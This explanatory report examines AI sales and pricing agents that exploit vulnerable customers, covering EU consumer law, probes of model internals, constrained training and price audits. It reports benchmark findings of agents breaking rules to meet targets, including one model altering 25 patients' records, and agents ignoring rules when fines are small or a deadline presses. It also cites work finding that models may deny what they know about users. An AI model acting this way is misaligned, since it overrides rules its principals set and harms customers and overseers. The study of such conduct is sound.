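The phrase "reasonable certainty" comes from rules about children. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommended extending that ban to all online traders. The Commission's proposal does so, and also uses the phrase for prices charged to vulnerable people. The phrase suits age better than vulnerability, because a customer is either under 18 or not, while people can disagree about whether someone's debts make them vulnerable.

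The phone company probably doesn't have reasonable certainty about anyone. The chance that a customer who is charged €26 is in debt is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.1\times0.9}\approx 47\%$$

where $b$ is the share of all customers in debt, $s$ is the share of those in debt who are charged more, and $f$ is the share of everyone else who is charged more. If the company guessed that everyone paying €26 was in debt, it would be wrong more often than right. The agent doesn't need certainty, because it makes money from averages.

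Foreseeability is easier to prove, because a company whose prices rise when people ask to pay late could expect those people to be short of money. But the directive's current list of vulnerabilities doesn't include debt, and the proposed rewording would cover debt only if it were grave enough to impair the customer's judgment. A regulator would also have to show that the practice was likely to distort a decision, which a clearly displayed price of €26 may not do.

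The AI Act does not require knowledge, because it covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior. It also covers vulnerability due to a person's economic situation, but an extra €72 a year may not count as the significant harm it requires. The phone company could therefore escape both newer tests, since it lacks the knowledge required by Article 13 and the harm may be too small for the AI Act.

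### What models can infer about a customer

According to *Position* (2025), a privacy paper, Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could work out people's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. Newer results depend heavily on how much data the model has. The table compares each model's score, out of 100, with the score from always guessing the most common answer.

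| What the model had | Trait | Model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One real conversation | Gender | 59 | 50 |
| One real conversation | Age | 51 | 53 |
| One real conversation | Education | 33 | 60 |
| A chat history without explicit personal details | Gender | 76 | 52 |
| A chat history without explicit personal details | Age | 51 | 23 |
| A chat history without explicit personal details | Country | 86 | 26 |
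| The ads a person was shown over time | Age | 41 | 21 |

Some scores are accuracy and others are F1, a related measure, so each is best compared with the score for guessing beside it. The first three rows come from *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model Kimi K2.6 on about 7,500 conversations between people around the world and chatbots. The model beat guessing on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency.

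In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B did much better with whole chat histories. It took longest to infer age, typically needing 70% of a person's messages before its answer was stable and correct. The last row comes from *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), in which Gemini 2.0 Flash's age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average.

A phone company has years of clicks, payments and messages, so it is closer to the later rows. Stronger models than these are also now available. Sellers may learn more as people start to shop through AI agents. *When Agents Shop for You* points out that consumers have to describe something about themselves for such an agent to be useful.

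None of these experiments measured debt or vulnerability. A model also may not need to infer a person's group to treat that person differently. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models what salary someone should request, average recommendations differed by less than $900 between demographic groups but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's traits did. The phone agent could similarly react to questions about late payment without estimating who is in debt.

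### Does the company know what its model has learned?

Researchers can look for such an estimate with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a trait from a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This suggests an argument for holding the company responsible:

1. The model's internal states encode that the customer is vulnerable.
2. The trader could read those states.
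3. Therefore the trader knows that the customer is vulnerable.

The best-known support for the first premise is a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, whose probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal states of Llama-2-Chat-13B with 94–98% accuracy. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the conversations scored 92–98%. For socioeconomic status, the probe scored 97% and the simple classifier 96%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations while playing users with each trait, so the text itself revealed the traits. Garg concludes that the published accuracy can't establish that the model internally represents its user, though it may do so.

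Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes scored at most about 70 on real conversations when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing scores about 50. But a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) shows that a probe's performance also depends on how much data it has and how many inputs contain any evidence of the trait. A company could therefore get a low score on purpose by training its probe on too few examples.

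Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it encodes. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested prompts written in two gender-associated styles and signed with men's or women's names. Probes could identify the gender of the name with up to 72% accuracy, even though the name had no effect on the model's answers. Probes could identify the writing style with over 97% accuracy, and the style did affect the answers. To show that the phone agent uses signs of debt, someone would have to run the counterfactual price test on those signs.

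Whether a correlation counts as knowledge depends on what the agent's states correlate with. The phone agent's states may encode only "will stay at €26", which is true of many people who are not in debt, so calling this knowledge of debt would stretch the meaning of "knowledge". But a human salesperson who charged more to everyone who asked to pay late could hardly claim to be surprised that many of them were poor. The correlation therefore supports a finding of foreseeability much better than one of reasonable certainty.

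The second premise is often false. If the phone company rents its model from an AI developer, it may have no access to the model's internal states. To train a probe, it also needs examples of customers known to be vulnerable, and what the probe detects depends on who chose those examples. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, gives instructions for rating users' vulnerability that put more weight on expressed distress than on objective circumstances. A probe trained on such ratings might miss someone who writes calmly about crushing debts.

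Asking a model what it knows about a customer is not a reliable test. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) warns that language models may deny having knowledge about a user that they do have. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's predictions of how demographic groups answer surveys with real results. Estimates from probes, which read the model's internal activations, were 22–30% closer to those results than the model's own answers. But a simple average that ignored the group was closer still, so the probes' advantage was not evidence that the model understood the groups.

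Garg's result supports the second premise in one way. If word counts reveal a customer's economic situation as well as a probe does, the company can learn it from the messages it already stores, without inspecting the model's internals.

The argument is weakest at the step to its conclusion, because being able to find something out is different from knowing it. The law has a separate test of foreseeability for that reason. It also matters whose knowledge counts. Courts commonly treat what employees learn in their work as known to their company, but whether they would treat a model's internal states the same way is unsettled. If they never did, a company could avoid knowing anything about its customers by replacing its sales staff with software, but always doing so would make the company responsible for patterns that nobody there had seen or could have understood.

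A reasonable middle position is that the company knows its prices burden people with money problems once someone there has seen the pattern, for example in a report showing that customers who ask to pay late are paying €26. That knowledge is not enough for Article 13, which requires the company to know with reasonable certainty that the particular customer is vulnerable.

### The reward for not looking

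To protect privacy, Article 13 also says that traders do not have to process additional personal data to find out who is vulnerable. Without this rule, the phone company might have to estimate the debts of all 10,000 customers to protect the 1,000 who are in debt. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a privacy think tank, warns that checking for vulnerable groups could subject people to more invasive profiling and to sensitive inferences they never agreed to.

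The same provision gives companies a financial reason not to find out which customers are vulnerable. Suppose two companies use the phone agent, and one trains a probe that identifies 200 customers as being in debt, 180 of them correctly. Being right 90% of the time might count as reasonable certainty. If all 200 were paying €26 and the company now has to charge them €20, it loses €1,200 a month. The company without a probe keeps that revenue. Even the company with the probe has protected only 180 of the 800 customers in debt who were paying more.

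The word "additional" may limit this excuse. The phone agent already processes the messages and clicks that it uses to set prices, so a regulator could argue that the company has all the data it needs. The company would reply that a debt score is new personal data, even if it comes from old messages. Parliament and the Council could specify that a trader who uses data to set prices is responsible for what the same data plainly show. This would require no new data collection, but people could still dispute what "plainly" means.

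Other proposals would avoid the question of knowledge. The DSA Observatory wants the law to state that exploiting a "digital vulnerability" is a breach of professional diligence. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends banning prices based on tracking or profiling, except for price reductions. Nobody would have to decide who is vulnerable under this rule, but the phone company could get around it with the earlier coupon scheme, using a list price of €26 and €6 coupons.

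### Checking prices or checking for vulnerability

One remedy is to compare what different groups paid. The phone company's customers in debt pay €24.80 on average and the others pay €20.60, a gap of €4.20 that exists whatever the agent or anyone else knew. A few hundred volunteers who disclosed their debts would be enough to reveal a gap this large, provided they were reasonably typical, so the company would not need to know which of its other customers are in debt.

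The comparison still needs data about vulnerability, which can be hard to obtain lawfully. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* notes that the AI Act encourages companies to use sensitive data to test for bias, while the GDPR may leave them without a legal basis to do so. This is a bigger obstacle for illness or disability than for debt, because the GDPR's special protections cover health data but not ordinary financial data. A price gap can also have an innocent explanation, such as people in debt missing more payments and costing more to serve.

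A company can test its agent on invented customers to avoid using real people's data. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tests whether AI assistants exploit vulnerable people. It compares their responses to messages that reveal a problem, such as financial strain, with their responses to controls such as "Cost isn't really a concern for me." In each model's worst setting, GPT-6.1-sol pushed the customer in about 2% of cases and the other 11 models in 41–83%. With this method, testers find only the signals they think to include. A tester might write "I'm short of money" but never think of visits to the "pay later" page.

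Under the other remedy, a probe checks each customer before they see a price, and if the probe detects vulnerability, the agent may not charge them more than the standard price. False alarms are acceptable here, as they are in a filter for dark patterns, so the probe can flag customers on much weaker evidence than Article 13 requires. Suppose the phone company sets its probe to flag 950 of the 1,000 customers in debt, along with 3,000 of the others. The probe then protects 95% of the customers in debt, though only 24% of those it flags are in debt.

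The 5% of people the debt probe misses may have traits in common. When Llama-3.3-70B inferred traits from chat histories, its errors were concentrated among people who didn't fit stereotypes, such as women in technical jobs and older technology users. A debt probe might likewise overlook someone in debt who has a good job and writes confidently. The probe would also create a sensitive score for every customer, which the company could misuse or leak unless it deleted the score as soon as the agent had set the price.

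The price comparison is the better legal test because a company can't pass it by staying ignorant of which customers are vulnerable. The probe is more useful as a safeguard inside the agent, and the price comparison can show whether that safeguard works. But under Article 13 as proposed, a company that installed a probe could face liability for customers it identified as vulnerable with near certainty and still overcharged, while a rival without a probe would not. Judging both companies by their price gaps would remove that disadvantage.

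## How can the constraint be built into the agent, and does it hold under pressure to earn?

An engineer has to make the agent obey the chosen check, such as a cap on price gaps or cancellation screens. The engineer can withhold data from the agent, filter its actions, train it with a limit on harm, stop rewarding it for exploiting customers' weaknesses, or teach it the rule and why the rule exists.

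### Withholding data and filtering actions

The simplest method is to withhold all customer data from the pricing software, so its prices can't depend on who the customer is, whatever the agent has learned. If the agent is a language model, the engineer must also withhold the conversation, because a customer may mention that they have just been paid.

If the company withholds data from the agent, it gives up everything it could earn from personalized prices, including the extra sales in market A. Withholding data also doesn't prevent designs that exploit everyone, such as showing all customers six cancellation screens. If the agent still picks the products each customer sees, it can steer customers through that selection instead of through prices.

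A filter lets the agent keep its data but checks each action before the customer sees it. In the subscription shop, the agent proposes a price, a screen or a message, and a separate program checks the proposal against the shop's records. For example, it checks whether a countdown clock matches the time the offer really ends. If the proposal fails, the program substitutes a plain default, such as the standard price or one-click cancellation.

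The filter stops every violation it recognizes, even one that training has made the agent favor. But false alarms lose the company some sales, and an agent trained on sales will drift toward violations the filter misses. A filter is therefore most dependable for rules about counts, times and caps, which need little interpretation.

### Training with a limit on harm

The formula for the subscription agent's task says to maximize revenue while keeping harm within a limit, but not how. The usual method, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, is to combine revenue and harm in a single objective called the Lagrangian. With one rule, it is

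$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the agent's expected revenue, $C(\pi)$ is its expected cost under the rule, and $d$ is the limit. The new symbol, $\lambda$, is a price on breaking the rule. Training alternates between two steps. The agent changes its behavior to raise $L$, and then the training program changes the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

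Here $\alpha$ sets the size of each change in $\lambda$. $\lambda$ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same procedure, including the floor at zero. Without the floor, $\lambda$ could become negative and reward the agent for breaking the rule.

In the earlier example, six cancellation screens earned the company €1,500 per 1,000 departing customers, or €1.50 each, and made 200 of them pay for another month. Suppose each such payment has a cost of 1, so $C$ is 0.2, and the limit is 0.01, or ten customers per 1,000. If $\lambda$ starts at €5, the penalty for the six screens is only €1 per customer, so the agent keeps them. With $\alpha=20$, the next price is

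$$5+20\times(0.2-0.01)=8.80$$

The penalty is now €1.76 per customer, which is more than the €1.50 gain, so the agent switches to one-click cancellation.

This removes the six screens only temporarily. With one-click cancellation, $C$ is zero, so $\lambda$ falls by €0.20 a round. Once it drops below €7.50, the screens are profitable again and the agent brings them back. It ends up using them in one round out of 20, so on average exactly 1% of customers pay for an unwanted month, which is the most the limit allows. If the limit were zero, $\lambda$ would never fall, and the agent would keep one-click cancellation.

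Engineers have used the same method on language models. In Safe RLHF, described in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), one model scores how helpful each answer is and another scores how harmful it is. The harm model plays the role of $C$, so its mistakes become loopholes in the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also lacks a formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. It proposes a method that guarantees this with a chosen probability, though the guarantee still depends on how well the harm model measures harm.

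### Why an average limit can allow severe harm

Suppose the limit is an average loss of €1 per customer. The table shows three ways 1,000 customers could lose a total of €1,000.

| Who loses | Average loss | Average loss of the worst-off 1% | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses €1 | €1 | €1 | €1 |
| Ten customers lose €100 each | €1 | €100 | €100 |
| One customer loses €1,000 | €1 | €100 | €1,000 |

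All three satisfy the limit. A revenue-optimizing agent will tend toward the lower rows if a few customers are much easier to exploit than the rest, as in the experiments where models learned to single out vulnerable users.

If generous treatment counts as negative harm, the agent can offset one customer's loss with another's gain. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a similar effect "safety compensation". When a model was trained with a limit on average harm, about a third of its answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training. The paper's remedy is to count negative harm as zero, so that very safe answers can't make up for unsafe ones. This left only a few unsafe answers per batch.

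Other limits apply directly to the worst cases. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) covers two of them. One caps the average loss of the worst-off customers, which would rule out the second and third rows without distinguishing between them. The other caps the probability that a loss exceeds a given amount, but doesn't account for how far the loss exceeds it.

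A per-customer limit closes this gap. *Saute RL* (2022) adds information about the constraint to the agent's state, and aims for constraints that hold in practically every case instead of on average. For the subscription agent, that could mean giving each customer a harm budget of €10. Each unwanted charge reduces the budget, and once it is gone, the agent may show that customer only the standard price and the plain screens.

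Per-customer limits reduce the company's revenue more, because it can no longer offset a few profitable violations by treating other customers well. The main obstacle is that a shop can estimate losses for groups but not for one customer. Per-customer limits are therefore easier to apply to screens, reminders and price gaps than to losses.

### Removing the reward for working on a customer's weaknesses

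*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to constrain an agent without quantifying harm. It defines "delicate" state as a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what a good outcome would be, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent earns rewards for its actions, but not for any effect that passes through the delicate state.

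In the example of the shop whose false "almost sold out" notice raised purchases of a phone charger from 10% to 14%, the designer first marks the customer's belief about the stock as delicate. A simulation then estimates what the customer would have believed without the notice. The training program calculates the agent's reward as if the customer had seen the notice but kept that belief. The expected purchase rate in this calculation is 10% with or without the notice, so the agent gains nothing by showing it. The agent is still rewarded for lowering the price, because that attracts buyers without changing what they believe about the stock.

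In the paper's example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person had stayed on the path. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route.

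But if the person falls into the river by accident, the same agent takes the short route. This matters for sales because many customers' weaknesses exist before the agent meets them. An agent trained this way has no reason to wear customers down, but it would need a separate rule to stop it from charging €26 to people who were already in debt.

The method also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues promise only that the agent has no incentive to influence the delicate state. In a simulated content feed, the method slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Tastes still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes.

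That promise also depends on a good model of cause and effect. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method needs, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions. They must also choose carefully what to mark as delicate. If they mark everything the customer believes as delicate, the agent gains nothing by truthfully explaining that the charger fits the customer's phone.

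### Teaching a language model the rule and its reasons

A language model can also learn a rule from text. An engineer could train it on examples of sales agents refusing to show false countdown clocks, but the model might still show a false count of other shoppers. The engineer could instead train it on explanations of why false urgency wrongs customers, in the hope that the model will recognize new versions of it.

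Anthropic tested this approach on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Training on documents about the company's principles improved the models' behavior, as did training on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations better than training it on examples, at least for the kinds of misconduct tested.

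This method covers the widest range of conduct but guarantees the least. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its models should behave, says that clear rules make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate into behaving badly, but can fail in situations nobody foresaw. It says that good judgment can adapt to those situations but is harder to predict and evaluate. A sales agent can combine a filter for countdown clocks with trained judgment for messages that no filter could list in advance.

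### When a fine becomes a price

The law already puts a price on exploitation in the form of fines. Suppose exploiting a customer earns $10 and regulators penalize 1% of cases. A $500 fine then costs the company $5 per case on average, which leaves it a $5 profit. In general, a fine $F$ deters only if

$$F>\frac{g}{p}=\frac{\$10}{0.01}=\$1{,}000$$

where $g$ is the gain and $p$ is the chance of a penalty. If the company also has to return the $10 when it is caught, the fine it takes to deter it falls only to $990. An agent can make matters worse by learning which customers rarely complain. If it targets people whose cases lead to a penalty only 0.1% of the time, the fine must exceed $10,000.

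In constrained training, the penalty weight $\lambda$ keeps rising until the agent meets the limit, but a legal fine stays at the level lawmakers set. If an engineer simply subtracts expected fines from the agent's reward, the agent therefore learns when breaking the law is profitable.

Merely mentioning a fine can have a similar effect on a language model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest of these charged $2,400 more than the cheapest supplier without one. When the prompt stated the requirement as a command and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time, and Gemma 4 31B's compliance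 fell from 100% to 48%. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which a fine for late pickups led more parents to come late, apparently because they saw it as a fee. But five of the 12 models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast, complied every time with or without the small fine. Each figure is based on at most 25 trials, so only the large drops mean much.

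Deadlines reduced compliance more. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally, mentioned the small fine and added an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. An instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user wants restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. For models that weigh fines against savings, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amounts out of the prompt. That seems sensible for a sales agent too, since it needs the rule but not the cost of breaking it.

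### Agents with both a target and a rule

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces 40 simulated work tasks that pair a performance target with legal, ethical or safety rules. In one, an assistant has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model altered the records of 25 other patients to make them eligible. Other language models judged whether each run contained a deliberate violation.

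Nine of the 12 models in the main test broke the rules in at least a quarter of runs. The table compares four of them with their predecessors.

| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.5 and 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT (5.1 and 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro (3.0 and 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Grok (4.1 and 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% |

Only the increases for GPT and Grok are large enough to rule out chance. Softer wording didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17.5% of runs when ordered to meet the target and in 25% when the prompt only described what meeting it would achieve. Ignorance doesn't explain most of the violations, because when the researchers later asked the models to judge their own runs, those that had broken rules rated 61–96% of their violations as unethical.

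Claude Opus 4.7 got a perfect score on the benchmark but refused to pay refunds in the vending machine simulation. This may be because the benchmark states the rules in the prompt, whereas the vending machine company gave no refund policy. If so, companies can improve some models' behavior considerably just by stating the rule.

Whether an agent follows a rule also depends on where the rule is stated. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. The models broke the rule 4.7% of the time when the person assigning the task stated it, and 32.2% of the time when it appeared only in an internal document. When the software also pressed them to keep going until they finished, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%.

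In 98% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of violations, agents most often broke the rule by using an emergency option after the normal one failed, although the emergency option's conditions weren't met. A company that filters its sales agent's actions should therefore not let the agent override the filter. Violation rates with document rules and pressure again varied widely between models, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

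*R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) is the closest test to the subscription agent. It uses rules written for fictional Chinese companies, on matters such as consent, guarantees and when to stop contacting a customer. Eight models applied the rules correctly in 90–99% of single questions. When they had to sell to simulated customers under the same rules, they brought the conversation to a safe end without a serious violation only 3–17% of the time. In about 80% of the failures, the agent kept selling after the customer had set a boundary, such as asking it to stop.

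These figures probably overstate how often the rules failed, because a conversation that ran out of turns counted as a failure even if the agent broke no rule. Nobody has published a comparison of the automated scoring with human judgments, and the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. As a control, Qin and Zhao replaced the sales goal of one model, Qwen3-8B, with neutral assistance. The share of conversations with a serious violation fell from 68% to 54%, so the pressure to sell explains some of the violations, but most remained without it.

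Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 3% to 1% when it was asked to check its own drafts. In a smaller trial, adding a separate model call to check the agent's messages raised the success rate from 1.5% to 9%. That is still low, but the results suggest that a separate check works better than self-checking.

Stronger models may do better when the fines are large. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models run simulated online shops, which faced substantial fines for entering a market without the required approvals. Compliance violations were among the mistakes that set the weaker models apart from the successful ones. But the fines reduced profits, so the test can't show whether the successful models would obey a rule that cost little to break.

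Li and colleagues conclude that training should make rules limit which strategies an agent considers, rather than treat violations as penalties to weigh against its reward. The experiments support the same approach for the subscription agent. The company should state the rule in the agent's main instructions without mentioning the fine, and use a separate program to enforce whatever that program can check.

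### Should the agent follow the law itself?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law in general, instead of giving them one rule at a time. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order even if obeying it served the company. If a manager told the subscription agent to display a false countdown clock, it would refuse, as a human employee should.

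The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains in a review of the proposal that agency law assumes human agents have their own duty to obey the law and are accountable for violations. This stops employers from profiting by having someone else do the harm. Software can't be sued or jailed, so a company that replaces its sales staff with an AI agent removes that safeguard unless someone designs the agent to obey the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want developers and governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before the agents receive government power.

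The legal alignment research that Kolt and colleagues survey aims to do more than make AI systems obey the law. Some of it adapts lawyers' methods of interpretation so that a system can reason about cases its rules don't cover. Other work uses legal concepts to address problems of trust and cooperation.

The choice of interpretive method can decide a case. If an agent gets around a three-screen limit by using three very long screens, a textualist, who follows the wording, would probably allow it, while a purposivist, who asks what the rule is for, would not. A revenue-optimizing agent that could pick its own method would choose textualism whenever that earned more revenue.

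This is part of a broader objection that agents should not interpret open-textured law at all. Courts make such judgments after hearing both sides, and they explain their decisions, whereas a company's agent has only one side's account and earns more from a lenient answer. It would also repeat any mistake across millions of customers before a court could correct it. Kolt and colleagues themselves wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could not yet make the complex normative judgments that some legal reasoning requires, and that human concepts such as intent may not suit them.

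An agent that interprets the law doesn't usurp the courts, because somebody has to interpret the law before a court does. A marketing manager already does this when deciding whether a cancellation page is unfair. If the agent doesn't make that judgment, its designers have already made it by choosing what the agent may do. A court can still reject the agent's interpretation and hold the company liable.

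The reply is convincing about interpretation in general but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A company can reduce that conflict by having a separate model, whose reward doesn't depend on sales, do the interpreting, and by using the plain screen or asking a person when there is doubt. The agent would then turn down some lawful sales, much as a cautious manager does. Customers would still be exposed to anything the law permits, such as the $100 price in market B with a notice.

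### What AI companies' rules say about businesses and their customers

Companies often build sales agents on another company's AI model, so the model developer's rules apply too. Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build products on its models, and their users. In the subscription shop, the seller is the operator and its customers are the users.

Under Claude's constitution, an operator can restrict what Claude does but can't turn it against users. A seller using Claude may, for instance, tell it not to discuss rival services, but Claude should still tell customers who ask about them that it can't help, so they can look elsewhere. Claude must not mislead users in ways that could seriously hurt them or that they would object to. It also must not manipulate them against their own interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions, or help with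 clearly illegal actions against them, including breaches of consumer protection law.

OpenAI puts more weight on who gives an instruction. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which every instruction has a level of authority and higher levels prevail. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order as OpenAI, then the developer, then the user, and lists preventing serious harm to users among the company's aims. A shop's instruction to recommend the premium plan would therefore normally override a customer's request for an impartial comparison. How well the customer is protected depends on which rules OpenAI doesn't let developers override.

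These rules resemble consumer law on deception but address prices less. Charging a customer €26 instead of €20 requires no false statement or emotional pressure, so a ban on manipulation may not cover it. Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released months after publishing the constitution, still refused refunds in the vending machine simulation. And the rules don't bind a company that trains its own pricing software, which may be a statistical model of past sales that can't interpret written rules.

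## How can an outsider tell whether the agent complies?

Even if a company publishes a rule, trains its agent on that rule and installs a filter, the agent may still overcharge people in debt. A regulator, researcher or consumer group can check for this by shopping as a customer, inspecting the company's records and code, or running controlled tests on the agent.

### Shopping as an ordinary customer

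The best-known recent audit of this kind was of Instacart, an American service that sells groceries from other companies' stores. In September 2025, volunteers for Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organization More Perfect Union filled identical carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices, without buying anything. Of the 437 volunteers who reported prices from five stores, 193 provided usable data.

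Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was 13% above the lowest on average and 23% above it at most. Totals for the whole cart varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

The study's claim that these differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year is less convincing. That figure is 7% of a year's groceries, so it compares a household that always gets the highest price with one that always gets the lowest.

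Everyone shopped at the same store at the same time, so dynamic pricing can't explain the differences. But the study doesn't show that personal data caused them. Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. Random tests would produce differences like these. The researchers also compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for some stores, how often people used Instacart, and found no statistically meaningful link.

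The pattern of prices doesn't settle the question either. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If Instacart had drawn each price separately for each shopper, so many identical carts would have been very unlikely. It must have sorted shoppers into groups, but it could have done so by lottery or by customer profile.

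The study had quick effects. *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool* (Vimal, 2025) reports that within days the FTC demanded details of Eversight, Instacart's pricing software. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* explains that Instacart ended the retailers' price tests on 22 December but still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use behavioral data to decide on such offers, so personalized prices could continue as coupons.

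### How many shoppers does an audit need?

To find out whether one group pays more than another, an auditor compares their average prices. The number of shoppers needed in each group is

$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices vary among similar shoppers, and $\delta$ is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a gap that exists (80% power).

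If $\sigma$ is 10% of the average price, detecting a 5% gap takes 63 shoppers in each group. Detecting a 1% gap takes about 1,570 in each, or 3,140 in total. If only 44% of volunteers provided usable data, as in the Instacart study, the auditor would have to recruit about 7,100.

Prices in the Instacart study varied less. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest values, so for cart totals it was probably no more than about 3.5%. With 193 shoppers split into two equal groups, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 1.4% between their averages. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a large difference between men and women, for instance, but it could easily have missed a smaller gap or one that affected only a few people.

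Recording more items per shopper helps less than the number of prices suggests. The 193 shoppers provided well over 3,000 prices, but the formula requires independent observations. When a shopper's group determines the price of every item in the cart, 20 prices from one person provide little more information about who gets overcharged than a few would.

#### When the agent is learning

An agent that keeps experimenting also violates the assumption that prices are set the same way throughout the audit. Suppose it charges half its customers $40 and half $50 on Monday, learns that $50 earns more, and charges everyone $50 by Friday. If the younger volunteers shop on Monday and the older ones on Friday, the older group pays $5 more on average, although the agent knows nobody's age. Having everyone shop at the same moment, as in the Instacart study, solves this problem.

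An agent that responds to each shopper's history is harder to audit. A test account that looks at 20 products and never buys resembles a reluctant customer, so the agent may offer it a discount. If young and old testers all get the plan for €12, the audit finds equal treatment, even if the agent charges its older regular customers €14. Repeating the test from the same accounts doesn't help, because each visit adds to the history the agent uses.

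An auditor can ask real customers to share the prices they see. But customers differ in many ways, so the auditor can't tell what caused a price gap between two groups. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes using AI agents to operate fake accounts, which lets the auditor vary a user's traits separately from their behavior. For example, an auditor could build up two accounts with the same browsing habits but different stated ages, then compare their prices. Building up these accounts takes time, and a shop that detects them can treat them differently from real customers.

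### Inspecting records and code

Shoppers see only the offer. The company's records can show how the agent arrived at it, but only if the agent logs more than its sales.

| What the log records | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| The data the agent received about the customer | Whether it had banned data |
| The price, screen and message shown, and the time | Whether other customers got the same offer at that moment |
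| The alternatives it considered, with the revenue predicted for each | Whether it rejected a fairer option because that option earned less |
| Whether the offer was part of a random test, and the odds | Whether chance explains a price difference |
| The version of the agent | Whether a saved copy gives the same price when the customer's record is replaced |

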